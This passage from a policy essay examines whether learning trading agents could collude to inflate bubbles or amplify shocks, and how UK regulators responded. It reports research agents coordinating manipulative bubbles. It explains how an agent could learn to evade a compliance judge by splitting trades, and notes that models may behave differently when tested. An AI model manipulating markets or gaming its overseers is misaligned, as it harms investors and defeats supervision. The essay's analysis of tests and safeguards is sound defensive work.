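This can be profitable only if other traders follow price trends. Suppose good news raises the fair value of a share from 100 to 103. Speculators buy until the price reaches 105. Trend-followers see it rising and buy too, pushing it to 110. The speculators sell to them near the top, and the price falls back to 103. The economists De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showed long ago that rational speculators could profit from trend-followers in this way.

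In October, Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) highlighted research on whether AI speculators could coordinate on such a strategy. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2026) model a market with trend-followers, a few informed speculators, and arbitrageurs with limited ability to correct prices. The speculators face two difficulties. Once the price reaches 110, each gains by selling before the others, so a plan to sell together tends to collapse. If one of them cheats early and no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing the cheat.

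The researchers gave their reinforcement learning programs a planning module to account for how a trade now will affect later opportunities. When trend-following was strong, the programs learned to coordinate in creating bubbles and then unwinding their positions. They did the same in reverse with falling prices. A more elaborate form of price trigger sustained this coordination, again without communication. Goldstein reports that the programs pushed the price up further than a real rise in value justified, then sold until it returned to the true value. The simpler Q-learning programs did not produce this pattern.

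This is the best evidence for Hall's claim, and he did not have it in 2024. The programs learned to create instability because it was profitable, although nobody rewarded them for instability itself. Doing so took planning, an ability that developers are trying to improve. Still, the market had strong trend-following and weak arbitrage, the conditions in which manipulation works best, and a price that overshoots and then recovers is far less serious than a financial crisis.

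A study on a similar subject provides much less support. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained a "rational arbitrageur", a "manipulator" and a "retail herd-follower" on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. The manipulator had the fewest episodes of stress in its own returns, but they lasted longest. However, the researchers made it a manipulator by rewarding it for turnover (the amount it traded) and giving it a short time horizon. They trained each program separately, and the programs' trades could not move prices, so none could manipulate anyone. The comparison also relied on one training run for each set-up and on visual inspection of charts. The study shows how a reward function shapes trading, but it can't show manipulation emerging from the pursuit of profit.

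### Amplification without a plan

Profit-seeking programs could also prolong a shock without creating a bubble first. In a companion paper, Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, starts with a crowd of traders who always follow the last price move. Other traders can join the move, bet against it or stay out, and they close each position one round later. Their expected profits are:

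- **Joining:** λhq − κ
- **Betting against:** −λhq − κ

Here h is the size of the crowd, λ is the effect of each unit traded on the price, q is the probability that the price keeps moving in the same direction, and κ is the trading fee. Betting against the crowd always loses money on average. Joining the crowd becomes more attractive as others join, because their joining raises q, so traders that learn end up either all joining or all staying out. If they all join, periods of stress last longer.

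This result follows partly from the choices Aldridge allows traders. None can act as a value trader, buying an asset that has fallen too far and waiting for it to recover. Aldridge finds that market makers can steady prices, but they may all withdraw at once when too many traders join the crowd.

The paper is more useful on Hall's suggestion that a dangerous tendency could stay hidden. It compares a market in which traders follow price moves with one in which they trade against them. When the traders' effect on prices is as large as that of ordinary news, a run of falling prices lasts 6.3 periods on average in the first market and 1.2 in the second. Yet both markets have the same volatility, trading volume and frequency of losses. To tell them apart, a supervisor would have to check whether each price move tends to go in the same direction as the one before. By Aldridge's formula, about 27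 observations are enough to do this with 95% confidence. If the traders' effect is only a tenth as large, the supervisor needs about 2,700, and the traders may have changed their behaviour by then.

### Evidence from real markets

No one has publicly documented a case of a trading program in a real market learning by itself to collude or to amplify a shock. Researchers have found manipulation in shares and cryptocurrencies, as Aldridge and colleagues note, but public data do not label traders by type. Goldstein says nobody has data on which market participants use which algorithms. The lack of a known case is therefore only weak evidence that none has occurred.

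Reinforcement learning is already used in real markets, but in a limited form that is very different from a network that chooses its own strategy. Dou and colleagues cite an order type on the Nasdaq stock exchange that uses it, which US regulators have approved.

The cryptocurrency prices that Aldridge and colleagues collected offer a small test of whether trading programs ride or create trends. Between March 2024 and February 2026, hours with losses of more than 2% clustered together, which the researchers attribute to alternating calm and volatile periods. But one hour's return barely helped predict the direction of the next. Any such effect in those markets was too weak or too brief to show up in two years of hourly prices.

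## Rule training, stress tests and what regulators have done since

Flo might learn to sell in order to trigger a fund's forced sales. Market abuse law deters human traders from doing this, and Hall asked whether a neural network could learn to comply with the same law.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in financial markets, enforces the UK Market Abuse Regulation. The regulation forbids trades and orders that give, or are likely to give, a misleading signal about an asset's supply, demand or price. Its examples include algorithmic orders that do this by starting or worsening a trend. A firm can break the rule without intending to, because a trade or order only has to be likely to mislead. This helps the FCA when a neural network makes the trades and nobody can prove intent.

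These rules address Flo's amplification of shocks better than its collusion. A network could follow the market abuse rules and still collude. In the earlier example, a speculator that buys 3 units instead of 4, because caution has been profitable before, sends no obviously misleading signal.

### Teaching a network the rule book

Hall based his idea of rule training on constitutional training, which the AI developer Anthropic described in a 2022 paper, *Constitutional AI*. In the first stage, a language model answers a request, criticises its own answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model gives two answers to each request, and a language model picks the one that better fits a principle. Developers use those choices to train another network to score answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring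 answers more likely. People write the principles but no longer have to judge each harmful answer. Hall noted Anthropic's claim that this method made harmful behaviour less likely and improved the trade-off between being helpful and being harmless.

Suppose Flo proposes to sell just before the price reaches the level at which a fund must sell. A judging model would compare the order and the state of the market with the rule against misleading signals, then give the order a low score. Training would then make Flo less likely to propose such orders.

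Anthropic's method needs a model that can read a principle and state its objections. Flo can't do either, because it only turns market data into orders. Its developers would have to attach a language model as a judge or translate the rules into penalties in Flo's reward function. Translating the rules is hard because the same action can be legal or illegal depending on its purpose. Cancelling an order is normal if a trader has changed her mind, but it is abuse if she placed the order only to mislead others. Anthropic's method would be easier to use on language-model traders like those that Ross and colleagues studied.

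Hall expected each firm to build the rules into its models in its own way. He thought regulators or trading venues could require an agent's "constitution" to include their rule books, but he wasn't sure they needed to. Managers are already responsible for what their algorithms do, so they should already be training them with the rules in mind. He suggested a market-wide discussion of good practice instead.

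He also thought one round of rule training would not be enough. A firm would have to update the training if it found its agent departing from what the regulator intended, and it would have to keep reinforcing the rules because later training can overwrite them. If Flo learns the rules in January and then trains only on profit until June, every update changes the same weights, and there is no penalty for weakening a rule.

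### Obeying the rules or avoiding the checker

Hall's hardest requirement was that tests should show an agent "valuing regulatory compliance itself", not merely avoiding getting caught. A simple calculation shows why training might not achieve this. Suppose a manipulative trade earns Flo 100, and a judge that catches the trade deducts 500. If the judge catches it with probability p, the average reward is:

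100 − 500p

If the judge catches 30% of these trades, the average is −50 and Flo learns to avoid them. But if Flo finds that splitting a trade into small orders cuts the detection rate to 10%, the average rises to +50 and training makes split trades more likely. Until then, Flo's record looks the same as that of an agent that values the rules.

Raising the penalty helps only up to a point. With a deduction of 2,000, Flo would need to get the detection rate below 5% for manipulation to be worthwhile, but it would also gain more from fooling the judge.

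The same problem could undermine Hall's advice to keep reinforcing the rules. If an automated judge does the reinforcing, more training could make an agent better at satisfying the judge rather than at following the rules.

Hall called deception by agents a challenge for AI safety in general but did not say how a test could detect it. One approach would be to create situations in which whoever judges the agent's conduct would allow something the rules forbid. For example, a supervisor could tell a language-model trader that its firm's surveillance team ignores a type of order that the FCA forbids, then see whether the trader starts placing such orders.

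This wouldn't work with Flo, which has no beliefs about regulators that anyone could change by telling it something. Its testers would have to compare how it behaves on venues where its past violations brought penalties with how it behaves on venues where they did not.

### Stress tests for an agent's motives

Financial firms mostly use stress tests to find out whether they would lose too much money in a severe shock. Hall wanted three changes for deep trading agents.

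The first change was to build scenarios by searching for the conditions in which an agent behaves worst. If a simple program sells a little after a 5% fall and more after a 10% fall, a manager can guess what it will do after 7%. A neural network may do something quite different at 7%, so a few standard scenarios could miss the problem. The second change was to study the agent's reaction function as well as its losses, and to look for hidden incentives to amplify shocks. An agent that profits in a crash would easily pass an ordinary test, even if it had helped to cause the crash. The third was to keep testing, because the agent may forget its training or change as its rivals learn to influence it.

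Hall did not set out a procedure, but a test of Flo in a multi-agent sandbox could go like this:

1. The firm fills a simulated market with value traders, market makers, other learning programs and a fund that sells after a 2% fall. It fixes Flo's weights so that Flo can't learn during the test.
2. Bad news cuts an asset's fair value by 3%. The firm runs the market twice with the same news and the same random orders, once with Flo and once with a simple program in its place. If the price falls by 6% at its lowest with Flo and by 4% without it, Flo has made the fall 1.5 times as large.
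3. A second program varies the size of the shock, its timing and the number of other buyers, looking for the combination that makes this ratio as high as possible.
4. The firm changes the fund's selling point from 2% to 3% and gives Flo enough price history to detect the change. If Flo's early selling moves too, Flo is probably targeting the fund. The firm then removes the bad news altogether. If Flo still pushes the price towards the selling point, it is starting shocks as well as enlarging them.
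5. The firm repeats the test after every retraining, and after giving the rival programs time to learn from Flo. It keeps some scenarios out of Flo's training so that Flo can't simply learn to pass.

The firm should also record whether price moves tend to continue in the same direction, because Aldridge showed that volatility and trading volume can look normal while traders prolong each fall.

This test is weakest in how it represents the rest of the market, because a firm doesn't have its competitors' agents and would have to use imitations or copies of its own. A supervisor could ask several firms to put their agents into one sandbox, which would also show how the agents behave together. The Bank has run a similar exercise with people, the system-wide exploratory scenario, in which financial firms went through a simulated stress over several rounds and learned of each other's actions as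 they went.

A stress test that found no problems would also be less informative than one that did. In *Agents of change*, a 2026 speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, noted evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real life.

### From one member's speech to the committee's agenda

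Hall said in Exeter that the Bank and the FCA would survey firms' use of machine learning later that month. The two regulators published the results in November 2024. Three-quarters of the firms that responded used AI, but only 2% of the uses they reported involved fully autonomous decisions. By then Breeden (2024) had also taken up the subject in *Engaging with the machine*, which started from the premise that generative AI models differ from earlier modelling technology because they can learn and evolve autonomously and quickly.

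In April 2025, the FPC published its own report on AI in the financial system, raising much the same concerns as Hall, who had spoken only for himself. Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns* reported the committee's warning that trading bots might converge on similar strategies, and might learn that volatility was profitable and act to create it. The Guardian's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit* (2025) led with the possibility of programs "intentionally creating crises", although a program like Flo could do this without anything like human intention.

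Trading was one of four subjects the FPC decided to watch, along with AI in the main financial decisions of banks and insurers, dependence on AI suppliers, and cyber attacks. The next month, the Bank and the FCA set up an AI Consortium with members from finance, technology and universities. One of its workshops studies how AI might speed up contagion in markets. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), another planned to explore how firms could monitor and govern uses that give AI models more autonomy in carrying out decisions.

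Hall told the Treasury Committee in October 2025 that he saw no systemic risk yet, but he named herding and closer links between important sectors, such as gilt trading, as possible risks. Commons reported that if the Bank found a problem, it would tend to speak first to the firms involved and then to regulators. Gerace (2025), in *AI in finance not a systemic risk yet but needs monitoring*, stressed Hall's point that the subject needed constant vigilance.

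In their report, the MPs accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach and said that the Bank and the FCA must run stress tests specifically for AI. Breeden (2026) rejected the accusation in a letter dated 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, and listed the Bank's work. She agreed that stress testing was valuable but did not promise a separate AI test, saying instead that the Bank would include AI scenarios in its existing exercises.

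Most of those scenarios concern how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and markets, such as a fall in the shares of AI companies. They do not test how a trading agent reacts to a shock, which is the test Hall proposed. Breeden described work with other central banks that comes closer, simulating AI agents trading in markets to learn when they herd and whether their objectives could take account of public policy. The FPC also asked the Bank and the FCA for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. The Bank was active, but almost all of its work was monitoring and research.

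In her Sintra speech on 30 June, Breeden went beyond Hall's 2024 proposal that each manager have a kill switch. She asked whether markets might need circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A market-wide pause avoids the problem of some firms switching off while others keep selling, but it also stops investors who would buy. Breeden also doubted that a person could realistically approve every action an agent took, and said existing regulatory frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". That September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation, as Popowicz (2026) reported for *Central Banking*.

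Hall returned to the subject in November. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall said autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the provision of liquidity. He had given the first two warnings in 2024, when he discussed liquidity mainly as something collusion could harm. Listing it separately may be a change of emphasis, but a reporter's one-sentence summary is weak evidence for that.

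Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that AI agents had become more sophisticated since July, and that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control agents, both individually and in groups. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the FPC still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. The committee wanted safeguards to grow as firms gave agents more authority, and recognised that agents could amplify stress even if each one worked as intended.

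### What firms actually have to do

None of these speeches and reports created a binding rule for trading firms. After speeches on AI agents by the Bank and the FCA, the law firm Burges Salmon told clients, "Nothing specifically has just changed," though it thought the regulators' clearer message had practical implications for firms.

The rules that bind trading firms most directly, including the market abuse rules, are older than Hall's speech. Since 2018, UK rules on algorithmic trading have required firms to test their algorithms and to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Hall's firm-level kill switch already had a legal basis, at least for unfilled orders. But these rules do not necessarily require a firm to train an agent on the rule book, test it alongside other firms' agents or search it for hidden incentives.

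In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, issued principles for how it expects banks to manage the risks of models. It wrote them partly with AI in mind, but they don't cover a hedge fund running a network like Val.

In November 2024, after the speech, the Bank and the FCA published one set of binding rules for critical third parties, which are outside suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Treasury decides which companies the rules cover, and it had not chosen any when Breeden wrote to MPs in April 2026. The committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of the year. Designation would help if a supplier's service failed, but a model can still give every client the same bad trade when it is working properly.

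The Financial Stability Board (FSB), a body of central banks, regulators and finance ministries chaired by Bailey, has produced 12 practices for responsible AI adoption. They cover management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management, according to Business Quarter. The FSB cannot make law, so their effect depends on how far national regulators and firms adopt them.

### A sandbox for central banks

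Project Logos is the official project closest to Hall's proposals. The London and Eurosystem centres of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) Innovation Hub run it with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The BIS is owned by central banks, and its hub develops technology for them.

BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a project that uses agent-based modelling, in which a market's behaviour emerges from the choices of many simulated decision-makers. Some of the simulated asset managers follow fixed rules, and others are language models. Researchers test both kinds under controlled conditions and compare how they interpret information, divide money between assets and respond to constraints over time. The aim is to learn what makes the managers' decisions more or less alike.

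A separate BIS summary, *Project Logos*, adds the aims of examining amplification under stress and exploring ways to change the agents' behaviour, both of which come from Hall's concerns. The BIS plans to produce a proof of concept and a report. It lists the project as ongoing and has announced no findings on its project page, so Logos is not yet evidence for or against Hall's warning.

The BIS environment is better suited to testing Hall's first warning than his second. Portfolio managers that read the same news and choose the same assets would be a language-model version of Val. Reproducing Flo would require agents that train on their trading results in a market that responds to them, as Dou and colleagues had in their experiments on collusion. The BIS describes its environment as a way to observe how language models allocate portfolios, not to train traders in this way.

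Logos also differs in purpose from the sandbox Hall wanted, where firms would test their own agents before letting them trade. It is meant to help central banks learn about agents in general. They could use it to find that a certain kind of instruction makes language models herd, but not to check whether a particular fund's agent was safe. However, BIS intends to leave a reusable foundation for later experiments, and central banks could perhaps build shared tests for firms on it.

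### How many agents are trading?

The Bank and the FCA ran their survey again in 2026 and published it in October. Business Quarter reports these figures for firms that answered the full survey:

| How firms used AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| To support decisions under human control | 80% |
| To take actions within set restrictions | 46% |
| With conditional autonomy | 22% |
| With broad autonomy | 2% |

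The shares add up to 150%, so a firm can appear in several rows. The 2% here is a share of firms, while the 2% in the 2024 survey was a share of AI uses, so the matching figures don't show that autonomy stayed the same. Seers (2026) reported in June that 52% of finance firms in a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey were already using agentic AI.

These figures cover all kinds of financial work, so an agent that acts within set restrictions might place orders in the gilt market or sort customers' complaints. On trading, Breeden cited a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board and said that firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She added that this could change quickly.

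Traders interviewed in November expected slower change. In St. Clair (2026), *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, they cited the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They have an obvious interest in believing this. Their argument about relationships is also stronger for large trades that people negotiate than for shares that programs already trade on electronic exchanges. Still, their view fits the FPC's judgement that important uses of agents remain limited.

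The survey categories could also miss some of what worried Hall, because a firm that uses deep learning only to find signals might not report a trading agent.
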